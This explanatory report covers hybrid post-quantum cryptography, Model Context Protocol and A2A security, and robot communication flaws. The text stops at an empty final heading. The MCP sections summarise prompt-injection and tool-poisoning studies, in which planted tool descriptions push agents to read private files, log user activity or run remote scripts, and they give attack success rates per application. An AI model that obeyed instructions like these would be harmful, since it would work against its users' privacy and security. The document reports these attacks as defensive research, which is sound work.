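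1. The two computers run both key agreements and obtain two secrets, s₁ from X25519 and s₂ from ML-KEM.
2. Each computer puts both secrets through a one-way function to produce the key for the conversation, K = H(s₁, s₂).
3. An attacker who learns only s₁ still has to guess s₂, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and cannot work out part of K from half of the input.

In a hybrid, an attacker has to defeat both algorithms to read any message. An intruder in a company that runs two operating systems, by contrast, can choose the weaker one, which was Schneier's objection to having two. If users were instead split between two algorithms, a break in one would expose fewer people, but each person would still depend on a single algorithm.

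Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, in a hybrid with X25519. When SIKE was broken three years later, X25519 still protected any recordings of that traffic. If the test had used SIKE alone, anyone who had kept recordings could have read them. A reserve algorithm can't protect old messages like this, because users switch to it only after they learn of the break.

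The combination protects only against failures of the algorithms:

| What goes wrong | Can an attacker read the hybrid conversation? |
|---|---|
| Someone breaks X25519 | No |
| Someone breaks ML-KEM | No |
| Someone breaks both | Yes |
| The server leaks its memory, as with Heartbleed | Yes, if the leak includes the conversation's key |
| The random numbers are predictable, as with Dual_EC_DRBG | Yes, because both secrets come from the same generator |
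| A faulty program lets an attacker switch the hybrid off | Yes, if the attacker can break whatever replaces it |

A hybrid also adds code, which can introduce new faults. In 2023, researchers found that the running time of the reference software for Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, could reveal information about the key. The fault did not affect the algorithm itself, but several other libraries had it too, some because their developers had copied the reference code.

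How much a hybrid helps depends on whether the same event would break both halves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone breaks X25519 within twenty years and a 4% chance that someone breaks ML-KEM. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%, half the risk of using ML-KEM alone. But a quantum computer that could break ML-KEM would almost certainly break X25519 too. If X25519 is also broken in 90% of the cases where ML-KEM is, the chance of both is 3.6%, only slightly below 4%. The hybrid mostly protects against an early break of ML-KEM by a conventional computer, like the one that ended SIKE. For secrets that must last decades, a hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would be a better match, though slower.

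Signatures need a stricter rule. The receiver must require two valid signatures, so that an attacker has to forge both. If it accepts either one to stay compatible with older senders, the attacker can forge whichever is easier, and the second algorithm adds no protection against forgery. The new rear devices on freight trains have the same problem for as long as they accept the old command.

### Replacing an algorithm without rebuilding the system

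Cryptographic agility is the ability to change algorithms quickly. In an agile system, each message includes an identifier for its algorithm, and the encryption code is in a separate component that the owner can update. Owners also need an inventory of where they use each algorithm and a way to issue new keys to every device.

Systems that use encryption must be able to remove an algorithm as well as add one. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the deliberately weak encryption that American export rules had required in the 1990s, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use it. Keeping old options lets customers with old software connect, but it exposes everyone else to attacks on the weakest option.

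Removing a weakened standard is usually slow. In 2005, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues showed that SHA-1, a hash function used in signatures, was weaker than its designers had intended. Researchers produced the first practical forgery twelve years later, in 2017, but many users needed more time than that to replace SHA-1. NIST's deadline for ending its use is the end of 2030. Some equipment cannot be updated because its encryption is fixed in hardware. For that reason, the NSA has warned buyers that equipment without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

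### The warnings of December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Outside cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier assessed it in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that breaking the current standards with this attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few.

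The result still matters for long-term confidence in these standards. The attack's advantage appears as each structured block of the lattice grows, but the standards fix the block size at 256 and increase security by adding blocks. The group expected the attack to improve but did not know whether the improvements would ever make the standards easier to break. It recommended continuing the migration because a quantum computer could break the older algorithms with far fewer resources. It also found the results encouraging for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit.

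Two days later, in a separate warning, ONCD (the White House's cyber office), the NSA and CISA jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. On the same day, the NSA (2026) advised owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice within hours, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026).

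NIST (2026) followed on 3 December, saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but naming no vulnerable algorithm. Soghoian adds that NIST promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards. Under an executive order of June 2026, the most important federal systems already had until 2030 to change key agreement and until 2031 to change signatures, with everything else due by 2035.

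Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave the fullest account on 5 December, confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and brought forward their own migration by several years, to the first half of 2027.

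### What remains speculation

As of 5 December, neither the government nor the companies had said which algorithms are weak or how expensive an attack would be. The NSA told operators to look for several methods in their systems, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, but still allowed those two and RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, gives the most detailed guess in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). Valsorda concludes that the popular 256-bit curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack needs no quantum computer.

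Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew less confident conclusions from the same list, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The agency also tends to approve only one algorithm of each kind (Garrett 2026, *What do we do with keys?*), so an algorithm missing from the list may still be secure. This objection is good, because if the list would have looked much the same without a new attack, it is weak evidence of which algorithm the attack concerns.

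The other evidence is second-hand. Soghoian reports that Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. To cryptographers, "broken" may mean only that an attack takes less work than the designers promised. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been at a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Bellovin took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. Valsorda's reading fits everything the companies disclosed on 5 December, but a weakness in some other public-key method that the new standards replace would also fit.

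Owners do not need to settle this before acting, because the recommended repair is the same either way. How fast they should act depends on what they protect. Adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. If an organisation's messages must stay secret for ten years and it finishes migrating at the end of 2030, the old algorithms must remain unbroken until the end of 2040. Signatures are different, because a forgery does harm only if the system receiving it still accepts the old algorithm.

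Rushing the migration is risky too. Soghoian fears it would resemble the Year 2000 software upgrade without the years of planning and testing, and warns that it could bring down important systems. A rushed migration would also quickly move much of the internet onto new implementations, which could spread a flaw like Heartbleed.

### Whether AI makes one algorithm a worse bet

Old algorithms earned trust because many skilled people had tried and failed to break them. AI weakens that evidence, since a model may find an attack that people overlooked for decades. AI could also give users less warning. SHA-1's users had twelve years between the first serious attack and a practical one, and faster research could shorten that interval without helping railways or banks replace their equipment any faster.

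Suppose an algorithm has a 1% chance of a serious break each year, or about 10% over ten years. If AI raises the yearly chance to 3%, the ten-year chance rises to about 26%. For a hybrid of two such algorithms that fail independently, the chance that both break within ten years rises from about 1% to 7%. The hybrid is less safe than before, but the second algorithm now reduces the risk by about 19 percentage points instead of 9. The reduction is smaller if one new technique can break both.

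The usual argument against adding algorithms is that there are too few cryptographers to examine them all. The failure of SIKE supports this argument, because too few people who understood the relevant geometry had examined it. But AI also makes examination cheaper. At the price of the HAWK attack, searching for attacks on twenty algorithms would cost $2 million in total, far less than an emergency replacement across the internet.

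Such a search finds some weaknesses but cannot show that none remain, and twenty searches by one model may all miss the same weaknesses. Outsiders also learn little from failed searches if companies announce only the successful ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had put into each. It also urged NIST to standardise more algorithms with different designs, even at some loss of efficiency.

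That advice seems right for a small number of algorithms. Two or three for each job, based on different mathematics, could be combined in hybrids and would leave a replacement ready if one were broken. Each additional algorithm protects against the less likely event that all the others are broken at once, but it still needs its own software, hardware tests and maintainers. OpenSSL had trouble paying for such work even when almost everyone used it.

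## The Model Context Protocol for AI agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI agents to other software, letting them read files, query databases or send messages through programs that other people wrote. It reached its fifth version about 20 months after its first, whereas encryption standards take many years to write and even longer to replace.

Without a common protocol, every AI application needs a separate connector for every tool, so ten applications and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that with MCP, the number of connectors is the sum of the applications and tools rather than their product. Each application and each tool needs only one connection to the protocol, so the same ten applications and 100 tools would need 110.

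### How a tool request works

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant what otters eat, and the assistant can use a search tool. The assistant's application contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with an MCP server, the program that offers the tool.

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
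2. The application gives the model this list together with the user's question.
3. The model chooses the search tool and writes a request containing the tool's name and the input "otters".
4. The client sends the request to the server. Some applications ask the user to approve it first.
5. The server runs the search and sends back the results.
6. The application adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then answers the user or requests another tool.

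The model only writes the request, so either the client or the server can reject it. Both need to check requests carefully, because the model bases them on everything it reads, including web pages and tool descriptions written by strangers. If that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

MCP is mainly an interface standard. It specifies the messages between client and server, while developers decide how to present tools to the model and what a server does with the input it receives.

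### Origin, governance and adoption

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in early 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Contributors now propose changes in numbered documents, which working groups review.

In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Downloads include repeated and automatic installations, so there are far fewer users. One public directory listed more than 18,000 servers in late 2025.

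### Flaws in early MCP software

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE catalogue for MCP flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. Most of the 119 records concerned something else with the same initials. The paper kept 24, of which 11 were in servers, eight in clients and five in development kits. Twenty-one had catalogue severity ratings of high or critical.

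He and colleagues traced 18 of the 24 flaws to poor input checking, four to poor access control and three to gaps in the protocol. Two flaws had two of these causes, and one had none.

Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, contained three of the critical flaws. It passed some values from the client to Git without checking them. Someone who could influence the model could therefore run commands on a developer's computer or reach files outside the permitted folder.

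The paper attributes the pattern to missing security requirements in MCP rather than to isolated mistakes by developers. It labels 21 of the 24 flaws as involving no gap in the protocol, and the other three are debatable, so its labels give this explanation limited support. Two of those three let a malicious web page reach an MCP server on the visitor's computer. MCP includes a warning with advice on preventing this, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-11624*, an entry on a similar flaw in a Google server. The third was an inefficient text-matching routine in a development kit, which looks like an ordinary programming error.

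The sample is also small and includes only published flaws. It is good evidence that MCP developers often failed to check input, but it doesn't reliably show how common each kind of flaw is.

### A flaw in a shared development kit

Two of the 24 flaws were in the development kit for the programming language TypeScript. The kit originally left protection against malicious web pages switched off, so a developer unaware of the problem could build a vulnerable server without making any other mistake. The other flaw let an attacker send text that took the kit so long to process that the server stopped responding.

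Products that relied on the affected parts of the kit inherited these flaws. As with Heartbleed, the flaws were in a shared implementation. The project switched on the missing protection in version 1.24.0 of the kit, but each product's maker then had to adopt that version, and each user had to install the maker's update.

Even so, one change to a kit can save thousands of developers from each making it themselves. Researchers at the security company OX made a similar argument about how MCP runs commands on a computer, which they said could let attackers take over as many as 200,000 servers. They raised the issue with Anthropic several times from November 2025, but Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the design, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). That answer is reasonable only if developers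 know they must check commands themselves. Seven of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues studied let attackers insert commands, which suggests that some developers do not know this.

### The same flaw in five organisations

Organisations that write their own code can still make the same mistake. Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (October 2026) that five such organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five cases.

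A server with a flaw called server-side request forgery contacts an address from the agent without first checking where the address leads. An attacker who can steer the agent can use the server to reach an organisation's internal systems.

Google's server checked the input but did not safely restrict redirects, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked each address against a list of approved sites, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw did not come from Amazon's code.

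The public catalogue lists Google's flaw with a severity of 8.0 out of 10. Much of what Stanciuc reports about the other four comes from Mohiuddin, who also says that five servers belonging to US federal bodies have unresolved findings.

In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural. He predicted that, if so, teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. He took the five repairs as confirmation.

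### Whether the protocol is to blame

The prediction came true, but it could have come true even if MCP had not contributed to the flaw. *Otto Support*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, describes request forgery as an old web vulnerability in a new form. Developers of ordinary websites have made the same mistake for years without sharing any code.

The number of cases doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on how many servers Mohiuddin examined. If one server in twenty has the flaw, for whatever reason, someone who checks 100 servers will find about five.

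The security company CloudSEK cites a scan of more than 7,000 MCP servers that found 36.7% vulnerable to request forgery. That rate is high, but we would need the rate for similar programs that fetch addresses without MCP to tell whether MCP raised it.

The JPMorgan case suggests that the flaw came from the developers rather than the protocol. Amazon's original followed the same protocol without the flaw, and one of JPMorgan's two tools made the check that the other lacked. Eckhardt and Lee's model also explains how separate teams can fail together when a task is difficult. Checking an address is harder than it looks, because the same address can lead to a harmless site when a program checks it and somewhere else when the program connects.

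Mohiuddin argued against the protocol in a June draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The draft, which has no official standing, states that MCP has no binding security requirements. This is overstated, since the July 2026 version has binding rules on authentication. The specification also mentions request forgery, though in a passage about fetching data for authentication, not about tools.

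Written guidance does not always prevent security flaws. According to CraftedSignal, a vulnerability tracker, one security framework for MCP left out the protections against request forgery that MCP describes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) records the same type of flaw in ToolHive, a program that runs untrusted MCP servers in isolation. When ToolHive looked up how to authenticate to a remote server, it contacted addresses that the server controlled, and did so outside the isolated area.

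MCP probably did not cause the mistake of fetching addresses without checking them, but it makes the mistake more dangerous. It gives AI models a standard way to send requests to programs inside an organisation, and a stranger may have influenced those requests. Developers whose programs once fetched only addresses typed in by colleagues now have to check every address. Whoever is at fault, the MCP project could help by requiring the check and testing whether servers make it.

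### Seven clients under the same attacks

Applications also have to protect their users from malicious servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven applications in November 2025. The test server's tool descriptions contained instructions to the model, an attack known as tool poisoning. The four attacks tried to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link or run a script from the internet.

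| Application | Blocked | Partly succeeded | Fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues summarise attack success rates as ranging from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor, counting only complete successes. Five applications scored 0% by that measure, although at least one attack partly succeeded against each.

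All seven applications use the same protocol, so a buyer learns little about a product's safety from its support for MCP. Five did not scan tool descriptions for suspicious content. Claude Desktop and Cline asked users to approve requests, but users had to scroll sideways to see everything the agent was about to send.

Some of the difference came from the AI models rather than the applications. Cursor used several models by default, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each blocked three attacks and partly blocked another. Much of the protection came from the model refusing to follow the hidden instruction, so an application's protection could change whenever its maker switched models.

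The applications also made some difference. Claude Desktop and Claude Code used the same model but had different weak points, and Claude Code was unaffected by the deceptive link because it runs in a text-only window. A fairer comparison would run every application with the same model and repeat each attack many times.

### Attack success with and without MCP

In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much risk MCP itself adds. They built the same tools both behind MCP servers and as functions that an application calls directly, and kept the malicious text and prompting method the same. The experiment covered 847 attack scenarios, five MCP servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

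| Type of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document or other data | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated reply from a tool | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Prompt sent by a server to the user's model | Not possible | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The overall MCP figure includes attacks through sampling, a feature that lets a server send its own prompt to the user's model. The version without MCP has no equivalent attacks, but sampling attacks do not explain the doubling. The simple average for the other three attack types is 26.4% without MCP and 53.7% with it.

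Attacks that spread between servers increased most. An application connected to several servers gives the model all their replies in one text, so a reply from one server can prompt the model to send a request to another. With one compromised server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% when it was one of five.

Separating the servers made the agents safer but less useful:

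| Flow of information between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Maloyan and Namiot also tested an extension to MCP that verifies what each server may do and labels the source of its messages. They report that it reduced the overall attack success rate to 12.4%, and they give a rate of 8.7% for attacks between servers. The second figure is the same as their figure for complete separation of the servers, but they say the extension asks the user to approve requests by default. The rate in normal use may therefore be closer to 31.7%, or higher if people approve requests without reading them.

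The experiment used only five servers, and the researchers had built one of them to be adversarial. It also used the first version of MCP, and newer models may resist these attacks better. It is also unclear why MCP would make a poisoned document so much more effective, since the tools return the same content with or without the protocol. The experiment is good evidence that connecting many tools without separating them is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence against MCP in particular, because an application that calls tools directly can mix their replies just as freely.

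### Successive rules for authentication

The first version of MCP had no rules for logging in to a remote server. In March 2025, the project added login rules based on OAuth, an established standard in which an authorisation server gives a program a token so that it can use someone's account without learning the password. A June 2025 revision required clients to state which server a token was for, so that a malicious server could not use it elsewhere.

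The July 2026 version addresses a risk for clients that log in to many servers. An attacker who controls one server might trick the client into sending it a login code meant for another. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply includes that information, and must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.

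This protection has a gap because the rules only recommend that authorisation servers identify themselves in their replies. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project says in its release candidate notes that a future version will expect clients to reject replies without this information. Until then, old servers can still connect. Polish railways keep their old stop signal for a similar reason, but they have to replace radios, while most MCP users need only a software update.

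### The revision of 28 July 2026

The same revision changed how clients send tool requests. Previously, a client opened a session and received a session number. It had to include that number in every later message, and those messages had to reach the same copy of the server. Each request now contains all the information the server needs, so any copy can answer it. The project made this change mainly so that large services could handle more traffic, but other parts of the revision affect safety.

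Requests sent over the web now name the requested tool in a header, a label outside the main message. An organisation's gateway can use this label to block a dangerous tool without reading the whole request. Servers reject requests whose label and contents do not match, since an attacker could otherwise give a forbidden request a harmless label.

A server can also pause a request to ask the user for confirmation, for instance before deleting files, without keeping a connection open. The database company Supabase said it previously could not easily offer such confirmations because its server did not use sessions. A server may ask the user for something only while handling a request, which prevents it from displaying prompts at random.

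The revision also deprecates sampling, the feature with the highest attack success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment. Developers should not use it in new products, but it will keep working for at least a year.

The project froze the text of the revision in May and gave developers ten weeks to try it. On release day, all four of its main development kits supported the new version. The project must now add a matching test to its test suite before a major change to the specification can become final. It also uses this suite to rate the official kits. The project can therefore release a new security rule together with a test and working code.

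### Eleven flaws in the A2A specification

A public specification also lets outsiders look for mistakes that every product that follows it would share. Lotfi and colleagues did this for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. MCP connects an agent to its tools, while A2A lets an agent delegate tasks to other agents, including those of other organisations.

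The researchers used AI models to break the specification down into 929 statements, from which they built a map of 37 states and 76 transitions between them. They analyzed the map and found 17 possible flaws. An automated check accepted 16 of these. Human reviewers then removed one duplicate and four that existing rules prevented, and confirmed the other 11. One complete run of the analysis cost about $41 in AI fees.

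All 11 flaws remain even if everyone follows every rule and uses every optional safeguard. Three examples show what the specification leaves out:

- A2A gives each conversation an identifier but no owner. Another authenticated client that knows the identifier can add a task to the conversation and receive an answer based on its history.
- In a chain of agents, each agent knows only the one that contacted it directly. When a request for a password or other credential comes back along the chain, the user cannot tell which agent wants it.
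- An agent can advertise skills it doesn't have, receive confidential data for a task and return invented results.

Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most serious flaws, in conversation ownership and in chains of agents, to A2A's maintainers and proposed corrections. The steering committee responded and is working with them on the specification. If each company had its own private protocol, outsiders would have had to examine each one and report its flaws separately. The disadvantage is that the paper describes all 11 flaws while products still follow the uncorrected specification.

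### Old servers and new duties for developers

A revised specification protects only those who adopt it. Following MCP's guidance, Google's developers had added settings to their MCP server to restrict which websites could connect. But GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) reports that the code for MCP's first version, from November 2024, still let every website connect. When GitLab listed the flaw in May 2026, it affected only people who still connected using that version. Google also left the newer settings open by default to avoid breaking existing installations, though the server displays a warning.

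The MCP project deprecated that old type of connection in March 2025. The project now plans to support it for another year, so it may still be in use more than two years after the first notice. The Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation responsible for MCP, expects most servers that only look up information to need modest changes for the July revision. Servers that depend on sessions or run long tasks need a broader migration, so their owners have more reason to delay it.

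The revision also gives developers more to do because it removes sessions. A shop's server, for example, can no longer rely on an MCP session to remember a customer's basket. It instead gives the model an identifier for the basket, which the model includes in later requests. Gal Meiri of the internet security company Akamai argues that the revision leaves developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries, but "entirely" is too strong because the revision also tightened authentication.

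The project recommends this method because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. But the server must check that whoever sends the identifier is allowed to use the basket. If a developer forgets this check, a stranger who learns the identifier could change someone else's order, much as A2A lets one client enter another's conversation. The project recognised this kind of problem in its feature for long-running tasks. It removed the command to list all tasks because a server without sessions could not safely limit the list to the right user.

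Five organisations left out or weakened the check on addresses, so thousands of developers are unlikely to all remember the ownership check. The official development kits could include an ownership check that is on by default, but a mistake in it would expose every server that relied on it.

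## Communication standards in robots

MCP connects an AI agent to outside tools. The parts of a robot also need a common way to exchange messages, and many makers use ready-made software called middleware for this. Some of these messages drive motors, so if nothing checks who sent them, a stranger could move the robot.

### How a message gets from a sensor to a motor

ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is free middleware that many universities and companies use. Despite its name, it runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. A robot with ROS 2 runs many small programs at once, which exchange messages through named channels called topics. A program publishes messages on a topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them. If a delivery robot comes to a box in a corridor, for example, the messages travel like this:

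1. The laser scanner's program measures the distance to the box and publishes it on a topic for scans.
2. The navigation program subscribes to the scans. It calculates a lower speed and publishes that on a topic for speed commands.
3. The motor program subscribes to the speed commands and slows the wheels.

The scanner's program does not depend on which programs use its measurements, so a developer can replace the navigation program without changing the other two.

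ROS 2 normally delivers the messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an interface standard from an industry consortium called the Object Management Group. DDS has several competing implementations. Each program announces itself at network addresses predefined in the standard, and DDS then connects publishers and subscribers of the same topic, so developers don't have to set up each connection by hand. But unless developers add security, the motor program will act on speed commands from any program on the network.

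### Security that developers must switch on

An extension to the standard, DDS Security, can prevent this. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research, lists its five functions:

- Authentication establishes the identity of each program, using a digital certificate.
- Access control limits the topics on which a program may publish or to which it may subscribe.
- Cryptography encrypts messages and reveals whether anyone has altered them.
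- Logging records events that matter for security.
- Data tagging attaches labels to data.

ROS 2 leaves DDS Security off by default. According to *SROS2* (2022), a paper on security tools for ROS 2, the first version of ROS was for building prototypes quickly, and security was not a priority. ROS 2 inherited its security functions from DDS, but they were hard to use. According to the 2026 survey, teams often do without security altogether because of the work of configuring these functions and managing certificates.

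That work grows quickly as a robot gains programs and topics. In a robot with 30 programs and 100 topics, a developer has to make 6,000 decisions, because each program needs a decision on whether it may publish to each topic and another on whether it may subscribe. The developer will deny most of these permissions, but denying one by mistake can disable part of the robot. Certificates also expire, and a program with an expired certificate may be unable to send or receive commands, including a command to stop.

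The *SROS2* tools reduce this work. They can draft the permissions by observing which topics the programs use while the robot runs. A developer still has to check the draft, because it may omit messages that the robot sends only in an emergency.

Turning security on by default would protect new robots whose developers never think about it. But existing robots have no certificates, so their parts could lose contact with each other after the update. The MCP project could turn on a missing protection in its TypeScript kit with less disruption, because that change did not require every user to create and distribute keys.

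Even with DDS Security turned on, a robot depends on other shared software. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) points out that DDS Security relies on OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed bug. Two robots with different DDS implementations can therefore have the same fault. The paper also shows that a malicious program already running on the robot's computer could bypass the protection, because DDS Security assumes that the operating system is secure.

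### Flaws in six DDS implementations

In 2021, researchers from several organisations found flaws in the six leading implementations of DDS (cited in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, 2025). CISA then published an advisory covering all six.

Most of the flaws were separate programming errors, such as mishandled memory, that each affected one product. But at least four of the implementations shared a weakness that let an attacker use them to flood another computer with unwanted traffic. This weakness came from the DDS discovery rules, which the developers of these implementations had followed correctly. The rules let a new participant specify where replies should go without proving that the address was its own.

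The 2026 survey counts about 15 significant flaws in total. It also reports that the researchers found more than 643 DDS services in 34 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. Some were probably unrelated to robots, since hospitals, armies and factories also use DDS. But DDS normally runs on a private network, and developers who leave its security off rely on that network to keep strangers out.

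### The Go2 robot dog

The Chinese company Unitree makes relatively cheap robot dogs and humanoids. In October 2025, the security researchers Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai bought one of its Go2 robot dogs. Two days after it arrived, they found that it accepted certain DDS messages without authentication. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) explains that an attacker could use these messages to take full control of the robot's computer. The researchers tested one robot, and Unitree's security team then reproduced the flaw on several versions of the firmware, the software built into the robot.

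Unitree had already hidden these DDS topics in a newer version for ordinary customers, but the vulnerable code behind them remained. On the day Unitree asked them to test that version, the researchers found that they could also reach the code through the phone app. Unitree released a fix in February 2026, almost four months later.

Laflamme expects the DDS flaw to remain unfixed in the EDU version, which Unitree sells to developers who want to program the robot themselves, because hiding the DDS topics would prevent them from doing so. Authentication would keep strangers out without removing that ability, but every customer would have to manage keys.

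### The G1 humanoid and the risk of a worm

In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two security flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid that weighs about 40 kilograms. Both gave an attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could switch off collision detection and other safety checks.

One flaw again involved unauthenticated DDS messages. The other involved Bluetooth, which the robot uses for Wi-Fi setup. Anyone nearby could start setup without pairing, but needed the robot's secret key to continue. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot.

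Laflamme described the Bluetooth flaw as "wormable", meaning that a compromised robot could attack the next one in range. His test on two robots in one room showed that one G1 can compromise another, but not how far an attack would spread in a real building among robots with different software. Paganini writes that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but the evidence is narrower. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the EDU model, with firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed the flaws in other models.

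Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July, about two months after Laflamme's report. This blocked the attack as he had demonstrated it, and owners did not have to do anything. But an attacker who already had a robot's key could still use it until the owner updated the firmware. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly closes the remaining gaps, though Laflamme has not checked it.

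An earlier flaw had affected more models. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take over two kinds of Unitree robot dog and two kinds of humanoid through the same Bluetooth set-up function. They warned that the exploit could spread from robot to robot, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) states that all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code. A buyer who chose a dog and a humanoid for variety would not have known that both had the same flaw.

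### Vacuums that could command each other

Shark robot vacuums connect to a cloud service that their maker, SharkNinja, runs on Amazon. Each vacuum carries a certificate that proves it is a genuine Shark product, and it should be able to use only its own channel. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this channel to a private inbox. SharkNinja had set the permissions too broadly, so someone who took the certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to others in the same Amazon region, a geographical area where Amazon operates a group of data centres.

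The researcher who found this, known as tokay0, bought two vacuums and used one's certificate to control the other. On models with the necessary hardware, an intruder could also see the live camera feed, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Over 24 hours, tokay0 counted more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region. About 674,000 of these machines sent a reply associated with the command feature. Nobody showed that all of them would obey commands, but they used the same cloud service, so the number exposed was probably very large.

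Distance would limit a Bluetooth attack on the G1, but it made no difference within an Amazon region. The boundary between regions did matter, because Amazon isolates them from each other. A robot maker could similarly divide its customers into smaller, separate groups.

Fixing the flaw required only a change to the cloud permissions but took more than four months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and it had not been fixed when he made it public. He recorded it as fixed on 20 July. SharkNinja told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

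DJI's Romo robot vacuum had a similar fault. Hengesbaugh recounts in *Thought for the week* that one owner wanted to steer his Romo with a video game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated. He accidentally reached about 7,000 machines belonging to other people.

### An emergency stop without a login

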